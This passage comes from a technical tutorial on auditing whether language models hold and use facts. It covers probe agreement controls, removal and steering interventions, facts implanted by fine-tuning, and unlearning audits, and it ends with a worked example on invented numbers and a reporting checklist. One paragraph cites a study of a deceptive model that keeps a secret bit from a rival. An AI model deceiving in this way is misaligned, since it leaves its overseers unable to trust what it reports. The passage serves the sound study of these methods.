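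| Invented cities, case A | 50% | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Invented cities, case B | 10% | 85% | 82% | 0.17 |

In case A, the probes fail the test because they consistently pick out the same invented statements, so they must share some cue other than a fact. In case B, they pass this part of the test because both reject nearly all invented statements, which leaves little agreement to explain. High accuracy on real statements also leaves little agreement to explain. If the probes were 94% accurate on real statements, their 90% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.11, and nearly all of that agreement would follow from both being right.

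The researcher should decide in advance how large a drop in agreement to require. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, set a similar threshold by comparing probes for grammatical sentences with probes trained on shuffled labels. In the hidden state just before the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical, where there is nothing yet to detect, the two kinds of probe differed by −2.6 to +1.7 percentage points, so Li and Kim required a difference of at least five points elsewhere. For the Lyon probes, the researcher can likewise measure how much agreement varies at "in", before the country appears, and require a drop well beyond that.

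Two probes that pass have probably detected something the model learned about these cities. The researcher can check that this is the model's own information by looking at cities that the model places in the wrong country. If the model consistently answers "Chile" for Cusco, and both probes classify "Cusco is in Chile" as true but "Cusco is in Bolivia" as false, their outputs reflect what the model learned rather than the true labels.

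### Why disagreement does not prove absence

If the probes disagree, the model may still represent the fact in a form that one of them can't detect. In an example from Ahmad and colleagues, two true claims in English have hidden states (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two false ones have (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). A probe that uses only the first number separates them perfectly. In Arabic, the true claims are at (4, 7) and (6, 7) and the false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3). The English probe gives the true and false Arabic claims the same scores, 4 and 6, so its AUROC is 0.5, although the second number separates them perfectly.

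Llama-3B showed a similar pattern in Arabic. Its own verdicts had an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than guessing, while a probe trained on its Arabic hidden states scored 0.871. The model had information about the claims but didn't express it in its answers. Anyone who compared only its English and Arabic verdicts would have concluded that it lacked the facts in Arabic.

A probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model it is tested on. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes for grammatical sentences in 17 languages and tested each one on the other 16. Accuracy was lower when the two languages were less alike, with a correlation of −0.66. But four probes were at chance even in the language they were trained on, so their failure in other languages is not evidence about what the languages share.

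Sometimes no known answer can settle a disagreement between probes. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares two methods of detecting which language a multilingual model uses internally. The methods disagree, and the study can't determine which is right because nobody can observe the internal language directly. Factual probes are easier to check because researchers can test them on facts the model reliably gets right. If a probe fails on those too, its failure on other facts isn't evidence that the model lacks them.

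## Checking whether the model uses what the probe reads

The controls so far test what the hidden states contain and where that content came from. But a network can carry information it never uses, so two probes can agree about a fact that doesn't affect the model's answers. To test the last of the four claims in the first section, that the model uses what the probe reads, a researcher has to change the hidden states and measure whether the output changes.

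### Information that the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this problem early, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained networks of the same designs on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses. They fitted probes to predict the tense of other sentences from each network's sentence vectors. For one LSTM design, the probes were right 82.8% of the time for the network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% for the other.

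Most of this information came from earlier training. The networks started with pretrained word vectors, and when Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random ones, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In a simpler test, a network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks encoded the inserted letter less well.

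A language model differs from these networks because almost any feature of a text can help predict the next word. But a model that learned Lyon's location from travel articles may not use that fact when asked whether a statement is true.

### Removing a direction and adding one

Researchers use two main interventions. The first removes the direction that the probe reads:

1. Fit the probe on one set of cities. For other cities, record how strongly the model prefers "true" to "false" after a prompt such as "Lyon is in France. This statement is".
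2. Run the model on the same prompts again. At the layer and token that the probe reads, delete the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction.
3. Let the later layers continue from the changed state, and compare the new preference with the old one.

The deletion in step 2 is the one that separated general from narrow truth directions earlier, with the probe's direction $w$ first scaled to length one:

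$$h'=h-(\hat w\cdot h)\,\hat w,\qquad \hat w=\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

With the direction (2, −1) from the earlier two-number example, the state (2, 1) becomes (0.8, 1.6). Its projection score falls from 3 to 0, and so does the score of every other state. But the average false statement in that example also scored 0, so the deletion makes every statement look false to the probe. A more neutral version deletes only the distance from the midpoint $m$ between the two class averages:

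$$h'=h-\big(\hat w\cdot(h-m)\big)\,\hat w$$

Every statement then scores 2.5, halfway between the averages.

The second intervention, called steering, adds the direction instead:

$$h'=h+a\lVert h\rVert\,\hat w$$

where the dose $a$ sets the size of the push relative to the hidden state. A positive dose should make the model more inclined to answer "true", whether or not the statement is true. It will therefore correct some answers and spoil others, and overall accuracy may not move. The researcher should measure the change separately for true and false statements. *The Truth Was Never Gone* dealt with this cancellation by also running a version that chose the sign of each push from the true value of the secret bit.

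### Amnesic probing and the random-direction control

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the removal test in *Amnesic Probing* as a follow-up to ordinary probing. They removed six properties, some of them grammatical, one at a time from BERT's last layer and measured how well the layer still predicted words. To remove a property, they used iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly fits a linear classifier for the property and deletes the directions it uses. They stopped when a classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label.

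Deleting anything from a hidden state may do harm, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. This gives a baseline for the damage, as random directions did earlier for probe scores. The table shows percent accuracy for five of the properties. BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly before any deletion.

| Property | Directions deleted, of 768 | Probe accuracy before deletion | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
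|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet removing this information did not harm the model's performance. The 87-point loss in the first row is not decisive, because random deletions caused a loss of 82 points.

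Deleting information about phrase starts was harmless only at the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict and deleted this information from earlier layers, accuracy fell slightly, most at layers 5 and 7. A model may already have used a property before the layer where the researcher removes it.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three of the properties. Random deletions did more damage than the real ones for grammatical relations and for the 45 parts of speech, so the original method gave no evidence that BERT used either. They then tried mean projection, which deletes one direction per class, the class average minus the average of everything else. For the 45 parts of speech, it deleted 45 directions instead of 765. Accuracy fell to 65.4%,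 while deleting 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. BERT's last layer does seem to use parts of speech, but deleting them lowers accuracy by about 29 points rather than 80.

For a property with two classes, such as truth, mean projection deletes a single direction, the difference of means.

### Fitting a new probe after the removal

Many studies delete only the direction of a trained probe and treat the change in the model's accuracy as a test of whether the model needs the property. *Refit the Probe* checks whether the property is gone by fitting a new probe to the hidden states after the deletion. In one small model, trained to track whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd, the original probe's accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and the new probe's was 98.8% after it. Across three such tasks and five network designs, the two accuracies were within two percentage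 points of each other in 58 of 60 runs.

In an example from the paper, a model stores the answer $y$ twice, so that $h=(y,y)$, and the probe uses only the first number. Deleting that number leaves $(0,y)$, so the old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second number. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first copy, even though $y$ is still in $h$, but doesn't change if it uses the second, even though $y$ may be essential. Deleting what the probe uses therefore doesn't test whether the model needs $y$.

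The difference of means does better in this example because it points along (1, 1), so deleting it erases both copies. More generally, deleting it gives the two classes the same average, and no logistic regression can then beat a constant guess on those data. But the classes may differ along another direction in new statements, so researchers should still fit a new probe after deleting it.

*Refit the Probe* instead deletes directions one after another, as Elazar and colleagues did, and compares the loss in accuracy with the loss from deleting a random set of the same size. On the odd-or-even task and a task about reordering three objects, deleting a single direction removed at most 4.9% of the models' above-chance accuracy. Deleting the larger set removed 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, compared with at most 3.9% for random sets. An appendix reports single-direction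 losses of 19% and 32% for two of the odd-or-even models, so the difference between deleting one direction and deleting many may be smaller than the main results suggest.

A random direction is a fair comparison only if hidden states vary about as much along it as along the probe's direction. They usually vary much less, even when the two directions have equal length, so deleting the random one changes the hidden states less. The study therefore also included random directions matched for this variation. Deleting one of these reduced performance by at most 0.4%.

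Complete removal is harder in larger models. With 768 numbers in each hidden state, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within 256 deletions. On a bracket-counting task in small models, complete removal required deleting 100 of the 128 dimensions, and deleting 100 random ones reduced above-chance accuracy by 31% to 64%. Comparing targeted and random deletions of fewer dimensions, such as 32, was more informative on that task. All of these tasks involve tracking a running state, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to stored facts, but the need for a new probe does.

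### Measuring general damage

An intervention can also change an answer by disrupting the model in general. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad control for this when they steer along their truth directions, by comparing the effect on correct tokens with the effect on random ones:

$$\text{effect}=\Delta\log p(\text{correct})-\Delta\log p(\text{random})$$

where $\Delta$ is the change that the intervention causes. A push that lowers both log-probabilities by the same amount has no effect on this measure.

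Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, look for side effects in the hidden state itself. They use separate probes, which take no part in the intervention, to check whether the intervention changed the target property and left another one alone. In "The boy with the keys locks the door", the target was whether the subject, "boy", is singular, and the other property was whether "keys" is. On a scale from 0 to 1, two removal methods scored 0.33 and 0.30 for changing the target in BERT's last layer. A method that used the same kind of classifiers to switch singular to plural scored 1.00. Scores for leaving the other noun alone were similar, at 0.78 for both removal methods and 0.72 for the switch. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same two measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

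Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The changed hidden state matches no real input, and the checking probes have never encountered anything like it. The same may be true of a statement about Lyon with its truth deleted. Moving a true statement's hidden state to the false side of the midpoint gives the later layers something closer to what they normally receive:

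$$h'=h-2\big(\hat w\cdot(h-m)\big)\,\hat w$$

### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

Steering can change how truthfully a model answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction on 200 questions and steered Qwen2-7B along it on 617 others. Measured truthfulness changed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest push one way and the strongest push the other. The change was −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 for one at right angles to the learned direction.

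A direction that predicts truth well may still steer the model poorly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the change in the odds of the right answer over a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one domain multiplied these odds by about 1.05 on average, while the general direction, which had predicted truth across all domains, multiplied them by about 0.93. These effects are small, and the main results do not compare them with the effect of a random direction.

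Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses more systematically in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a series of directions from the difference of means $\Delta\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ within each class:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

When $\lambda$ is small, the direction tilts to cancel variation unrelated to the label, as logistic regression did with the fame of a city. When $\lambda$ is very large, the direction is simply the difference of means. Each direction served both as a probe and as a push. To stop a direction from winning just by disturbing the model more, they adjusted every dose to produce the same side effect on a set $N$ of neutral sentences:

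$$K=\frac1{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\parallel p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with the push, and KL measures how far apart they are.

The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But the difference of means was better for steering. On truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. The angle between the two directions explains much of this gap. Their cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, so most of each push along the probe direction went in directions other than the difference of means, and the limit on side effects allowed only a slightly larger push.

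For sentiment, the gap in steering strength depended on the texts. At first, a direction near the best probe steered the model 76% to 100% as strongly as the difference-of-means direction. When the probe and the steering used the same prompts, this fell to 22% to 54%.

Sadeghi and Becker also carried directions from one model to another. They fitted a linear map $M_{A\to B}$ that predicts model B's hidden states from model A's on neutral text, and a second map in reverse. A push $\delta$ is a movement of the hidden state, so it goes through the forward map. A probe $w$ is a way of scoring hidden states, so it goes through the reverse map, transposed:

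$$\delta_B=M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A,\qquad w_B=M_{B\to A}^{\top}\,w_A$$

Their clearest result was for the concept "unknown", which marks PopQA questions where none of a model's six sampled answers was right. Transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. Transferred differences of means kept 30% to 79% of the steering effect, measured by how often the model declined to answer instead of giving an uncertain wrong answer. For truthfulness and sentiment, the ranges were 81% to 91% and 44% to 93%, and by the study's own criteria nine of the 12 transfers were inconclusive.

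An AUROC close to 1 has little room to fall, which makes the probes look better than they should. On a scale without that ceiling, the "unknown" probes kept 82% to 92% of their score, still more than the steering directions. The maps also fitted texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, so some of the lost steering effect may be due to the maps rather than to differences between the models. Even so, a probe that works in two models is weak evidence that both use the information in the same way.

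Steering towards "unknown" did little to help the models recall facts. On questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently, it raised the share they declined by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 points for a random direction. But on questions where a model's main answer was wrong and another sample was right, it corrected 3% to 11% of the answers, compared with 6% to 9% for a random direction. The direction changed how willing the models were to answer, partly because most of the questions labelled "unknown" were ones the models had already declined.

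### What a null or positive result supports

What a removal test shows depends on the new probe as well as on the model's output.

| New probe after removal | Loss compared with random removal | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Still accurate | No greater | Nothing about whether the model uses the property |
| Still accurate | Greater | The model is sensitive to this direction, but the property is still available |
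| At chance | No greater | The model does not need the property in linear form at this layer and token |
| At chance | Greater | The model needs something in the deleted directions, either the property or a companion of it |

The case in the third row does occur. In one run on the odd-or-even task, *Refit the Probe* deleted 23 directions. A new probe then had 51.4% accuracy, but the model still solved the task. The model might have used a nonlinear form of the information, which a linear probe can't detect, or information at other tokens.

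In the fourth row, the researcher still has to separate the property from features correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues did this by giving the correct label back to BERT and retraining its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had also removed other useful information. This check can't help with the Lyon truth probe, because giving the model the label would give it the answer. The researcher instead needs statements on which truth and its correlated features disagree.

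If steering along a direction has a clearly larger effect on the answer than steering along a random direction with the same side effect, then the direction can influence the answer. This doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. *Refit the Probe* cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention changed the output through a pathway that was otherwise dormant. Showing normal use therefore also requires evidence from a complete removal.

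A null steering result may only mean that the push was too small or that the test could not detect an effect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe read the secret bit perfectly, but small pushes along its direction never made the deceptive model answer a rival truthfully in 1,000 trials. The model never did so without a push either, so the test could detect only an increase. The result limits that increase to about 0.3 percentage points at the push sizes tested.

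A null result is more informative when another intervention succeeds on the same prompts. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe on Minerva-7B separated true from false premises with 77% accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction restored the true answer in none of 25 prompts where the model had given a false one, while deleting the direction for the false answer's token restored it in 11. An intervention could therefore correct some of these answers, and the probe's direction was not what maintained the false ones. Information about truth might still have contributed through other directions, and with only 25 prompts, zero successes is compatible with an underlying success rate of up to 11%.

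## A worked audit of implanted and removed facts

Researchers can train a model on invented facts, train a second copy on everything except those facts, and run the same probe on both. The second copy is a never-taught reference, showing what the hidden states look like when the model hasn't learned the facts. Nobody can check this for facts the model already knows, such as those about Lyon. Unlike a network with random weights, the second copy has the first model's general knowledge of language and geography, so a difference between the two points to the added facts.

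To get a model that never learned a fact from its original training, a researcher would have to repeat that training without the fact. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes this as computationally infeasible for modern language models. Invented facts don't require it because a short round of further training is enough to add them.

### Implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treated it as true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama on both.

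They then fitted an ordinary truth probe at layer 35 of the edited model. They trained it on data from 200 general-knowledge questions unrelated to the implanted facts, so it could not learn the answers from training. An implanted fact passed only if the probe classified the false version as true and the real version as false. Most of the implanted facts passed, but the most egregious ones failed.

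Models given a persuasive system prompt also passed this test, without any fine-tuning. Yet when challenged, prompted models often stopped asserting the false claim, while fine-tuned models usually kept asserting it. A truth probe can therefore respond to what the prompt asserts, so passing the test doesn't show that the model has learned the fact.

The researchers also ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and included 20 more facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these topics and tested it on the one left out. Including implanted true facts kept the probe from succeeding just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

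| Kind of false fact | Example | Passed as true on the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | All |
| Event before the cutoff | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | None |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | None |

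Slocum and colleagues call the facts that passed "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge. That claim is too strong, because one probe's failure on a new topic doesn't show that every linear probe would fail. They are more careful about the facts that the probe caught, and warn that a model may represent a fact differently without disbelieving it. For example, words of surprise were much more common in the synthetic documents than in web pages, and the probe may have responded to that difference.

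The untaught model's results affect how to interpret the first row. In behavioural tests, the original Llama already favoured many of the false versions of events after its cutoff. The researchers had picked surprising real events, so the false version, in which the event didn't happen, was often the better guess. So the facts that passed most convincingly were also the ones an untaught model was most likely to accept.

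A reference model that was never taught the fact should also get the same amount of fine-tuning, on documents about something else. When Slocum and colleagues trained models only on synthetic documents, the models brought up the implanted topic in answers to distantly related questions, and their hidden states carried traces of it even when they processed ordinary web text.

Success on implanted facts may not carry over to facts from original training. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a probe to recognise texts that Pythia-70M had memorised in its original training. The probe performed at chance at nearly every layer on a string they had inserted by fine-tuning.

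### Removed facts

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular content, called the forget set, while keeping the rest of a model's abilities. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, argue that it often hides answers without removing them. The logits are $Wh+b$, where $h$ is the last hidden state, $W$ the model's output matrix and $b$ a constant vector. If a direction $v$ raises every logit equally, so that $Wv=\lambda\mathbf 1$, then

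$$W(h+cv)+b=(Wh+b)+c\lambda\mathbf 1$$

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, so information along $v$ can stay in the hidden state without affecting the next token. Only experiments can show whether unlearning leaves information there.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a decoder at each layer of the unlearned model. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's output matrix, learned from 80% of the forget set's answers, and was tested on the other 20%. In one example, when asked which year Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party, the unlearned model answered 2004, while the decoder at layer 28 produced the correct year, 2005. On three benchmarks covering invented authors, news and hazardous biology, decoders generally recovered more than the models' outputs revealed.

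The study compares unlearned models with the original model that had learned the facts. It reports no decoder for a model that never saw them, so the decoder may have supplied some of the answers itself. There are three reasons to take this possibility seriously:

- The decoder is large. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model in the study, the output matrix has about 260 million weights.
- The invented-author benchmark, TOFU, has 20 questions about each author in this forget set. A random split would put about 16 of them in the decoder's training data, where they could reveal an author's genre or nationality.
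- Answers about one author help with others. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of the authors. Its accuracy improved significantly on held-out questions, although it had never seen the answers.

The decoder results therefore show that answers can be recovered with the help of labelled examples, but not how much of this recovery depends on what the model once learned. Running the same decoder on a model that was never taught the facts would separate the effect of the labelled examples from the effect of that earlier learning.

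The study's relearning test has a similar problem. After unlearning with the GradDiff method, the model scored 22.4 on TOFU. Brief fine-tuning on part of the forget set raised the score to 31.9, above the original model's 26.7, so at least some of the gain was probably new learning.

A prompt can contain answers to test questions. Feng and colleagues considered an attack that puts 100 optimised tokens before each question and answers about 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions correctly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the prompt can hold $100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx1{,}500$ bits, and specifying that many answers takes about $1{,}300\times2\times0.55=1{,}430$ bits. This shows only that the answers could fit. To test the idea directly, the researchers optimised a prompt on a copy of Llama-3.2-1B that had overfitted to the test questions. The same prompt raised the original model's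 accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

### The same probe on a never-taught model

Rupa and Andy trained a small network to memorise nine secrets. As a reference that was never taught the secrets, they trained a second network of the same design on the same openings with random endings. They then trained the first network to imitate the second. They tested whether a probe could distinguish the openings of memorised secrets from similar openings, always using secrets left out of the probe's training.

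| Network | Probability of producing the secret | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised the secrets | 0.98 | 100% |
| Never taught | 0.000007 | 66.1% |
| Memorised, then imitated the never-taught network | 0.00003 | 92.2% |

The imitator behaved almost exactly like the never-taught network, but the probe separated the two classes much better in the imitator. It scored 26 points above the fair baseline, which is 66.1% rather than 50%. This is good evidence that a trace of memorisation remained, but it isn't evidence that anyone could recover the secrets, because the probe detects only that an opening belongs to the memorised group.

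The study's results for a pretrained model are weaker. On Pythia-70M, the probe scored 0.929 before unlearning and after three of four published methods. But 0.929 is the 95th percentile of the scores the study obtained with shuffled labels when it took the best of five layers. The probe barely detects memorisation in the original model, so an unchanged score is little evidence of what survived unlearning.

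A very low score can also mislead. After the researchers applied their own unlearning method, the probe got every held-out sequence wrong at the deepest layer, and someone reporting 0% accuracy might wrongly conclude that the content was gone. Rupa and Andy therefore reverse the predictions when accuracy is below 50%, as evaluations of contrast-consistent search do. With seven sequences, an uninformative probe then averages 0.656, so the shuffled-label scores need the same correction.

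### When only familiar phrasings look forgotten

TOFU judges unlearning by how closely a model's answers resemble those of a reference model that was never taught the facts. A model passes if a statistical test finds no clear difference between the two (p > 0.1). *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that this comparison gives limited evidence about whether other questions could still draw out the information.

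In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) measured how much such a comparison can miss. They taught nine small models four invented facts to be forgotten and four to be kept, using five random seeds per model, for a total of 45 cases. For each case, they trained a reference model on the same material without the facts to be forgotten. They then used several methods to produce 820 unlearned versions across all cases.

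Some versions closely matched the reference on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. But on new paraphrases of the forgotten facts, their loss averaged 2.82 nats below the never-learned level (95% interval 2.48 to 3.16), which corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher. Unlearning had suppressed the familiar sentences, but much of the knowledge remained.

One reference model isn't enough to judge small differences. When Yang and Yeung retrained references with the same recipe, the loss on individual facts typically shifted by up to 0.93 nats, and by up to 2.92 nats in the noisiest model family. They also tested the references against their own thresholds for successful unlearning. Only one of the 45 references met every threshold, so the thresholds were wrong and the researchers replaced them.

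Where no reference exists, facts that nobody taught can partly replace it. For each fact, Yang and Yeung subtracted the original model's loss from the unlearned model's loss, then tested whether the results were lower for the forgotten facts than for untaught ones. With $m$ forgotten and $n$ untaught facts, the smallest possible p-value is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}$$

With four taught and four untaught facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, which is too large to remain significant after correction for comparing up to 20 unlearned versions. With 16 untaught facts, it falls to 1/4,845. The test with 16 untaught facts flagged the taught model in all 45 cases and the reference model in one.

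This substitute fails if a model can predict the forgotten facts without being trained on them. TOFU's official version of Phi-1.5 that was never trained on the forget set had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on that set's answers, compared with about 8 on new invented questions. With the new questions as the baseline, every unlearned version seemed to retain the facts about TOFU's fictitious authors.

Output tests can also miss intact knowledge. Yang and Yeung subtracted 10 from the logits of the forgotten answers in the taught models. In 12 of 45 cases, the modified model passed every output-based check. The subtraction would not have changed a probe's result, because it happens after the last hidden state.

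### A complete audit with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A company trains a language model on documents about 800 fictional towns, each placed in one of ten real countries, and then uses an unlearning method to try to remove the facts about 400 of them. An auditor wants to know whether the model still has those facts, such as "Norminsk is in Peru".

1. The auditor trains five never-taught models from the same starting point, replacing the documents about the 400 removed towns with documents about other fictional towns. A sixth also goes through the unlearning step. Unlearning trains on the very answers it is meant to remove, so it could teach a model which answers to avoid, and a probe might detect that.
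2. In each model, the auditor fits a truth probe on plain and negated statements about real cities, and chooses the layer on other real cities. The probe gets no labels for the fictional towns.
3. The auditor pairs each removed town with its taught country and one other, so that every country appears equally often in both roles. The wording is new to all the models.
4. The score is the share of towns for which the probe ranks the taught country above the other. Guessing gives 50%.
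5. Before looking at any scores, the auditor fixes the remaining checks. The content-free inputs are statements about 400 fresh towns that no model has encountered, with countries assigned the same way.

In the first audit, the company had assigned countries to towns at random.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| **Probe on the unlearned model** | **74%** |
| Same model before unlearning | 93% |
| Text baseline, using words and parts of names | 50% |
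| Control task, with one random label per country | 94% |
| Those memorised country labels, scored on the real pairs | 50% |
| Content-free inputs (fresh towns) | 51% |
| Five never-taught models | mean 51%, standard deviation 2 points |
| Never-taught model after the unlearning step | 52% |
| Second probe, trained on companies and inventors | 72% |
| Correlation between the two probes' scores, after removing the label and surface cues | 0.38 on removed towns, 0.06 on fresh ones |
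| Change in the model's preference for the taught country after deleting the probe's direction | −0.04 nats (random direction −0.03) |
| Same deletion before unlearning | −1.20 nats (random direction −0.03) |

As with the city statements, balanced pairs make the high control score harmless. For the never-taught models, the auditor calculates the range in which a sixth such model should fall 95% of the time:

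$$\bar r\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac1k}=51\pm2.78\times2\times\sqrt{1.2}\approx51\pm6$$

Here $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $k=5$ scores, and $t$ accounts for the small number of scores. The unlearned model's score of 74% is far above the upper limit of 57%.

It doesn't follow that 74% of the facts remain, because the probe gets about half the towns right by luck. If the model either kept a fact completely or lost it, the share it kept is about $(74-51)/(100-51)=47\%$. Deleting the direction had a clear effect before unlearning and none beyond chance afterwards, so the audit found no sign that the model still uses this information in its answers. The results permit this sentence:

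The unlearned model's hidden states still carry more information about where the removed towns are than those of models never taught these facts, but we found no evidence that its answers depend on that information.

The second audit has the same headline score as the first, but a language model invented its place names to suit the countries, so Norminsk is now in Belarus.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
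| **Probe on the unlearned model** | **74%** |
| Same model before unlearning | 95% |
| Text baseline, using words and parts of names | 61% |
| Control task, with one random label per country | 94% |
| Those memorised country labels, scored on the real pairs | 50% |
| Content-free inputs (fresh towns) | 71% |
| Five never-taught models | mean 72%, standard deviation 2 points |
| Never-taught model after the unlearning step | 73% |
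| Second probe, trained on companies and inventors | 73% |
| Correlation between the two probes' scores, after removing the label and surface cues | 0.41 on removed towns, 0.39 on fresh ones |
| Change in the model's preference for the taught country after deleting the probe's direction | −0.05 nats (random direction −0.04) |
| Same deletion before unlearning | −1.15 nats (random direction −0.04) |

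With only the text baseline, the auditor would have reported a 13-point excess. The never-taught models reduce it to two points, well within their range of 66% to 78%. They can guess a country from the sound of a name better than the text classifier can, and both probes respond to that. This table permits a weaker sentence:

> The probe gives no evidence that the model kept the removed facts, because models that never learned them score about as well.

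This result doesn't show that the facts are gone. The excess could be as large as eight points, which would mean that the model had kept up to $8/28$, or 29%, of the facts. A sharper test would use only towns whose countries are hard to guess. These could be the towns that three of the never-taught models get wrong, and the other two models would provide the baseline on those towns. Assigning countries to towns at random from the start would be better still.

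### Reporting checklist

1. **Claim.** State which of the first section's four claims the audit tests.
2. **History.** Describe how the fact entered the model and how anyone tried to remove it, including the amount of training.
3. **References.** Give the number of never-taught models, how their training matched, and the mean and spread of their scores. If there are none, say so beside the main result.
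4. **Information supplied.** Count the labels, prompts and fine-tuning examples that could have given the probe or the model the answers. Feng and colleagues recommend setting a fixed budget for this.
5. **Data.** List what the split kept apart (entities, relations, wordings) and which data determined the layer and settings.
6. **Scores.** Publish raw scores with intervals before subtracting anything. If a score is below chance, report the reversed score too, with shuffled-label scores corrected the same way.
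7. **Baselines.** Score the text, the model's output and, where relevant, random weights on the same items.
8. **Random labels.** Name the unit that carried each label, the number of shuffles and the steps repeated for each.
9. **Content-free inputs.** Report each kind separately.
10. **Other probes.** Include every probe tried, how often each pair accepts the same false statement, and their agreement on content-free inputs.
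11. **Wording and format.** Break results down by both. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, the same attack scored 53.9% when the model chose a letter and 26.3% when it wrote the answer.
12. **Interventions.** Give the layer, the size of the change, the effect of a matched random direction, a new probe's score after any deletion, and a case where the intervention works.
13. **Known cases.** Show that each pass mark gives the right verdict on both the taught and the never-taught model.
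14. **Conclusion.** Write the strongest sentence that the results permit. For a null result, add the largest effect that they leave open.
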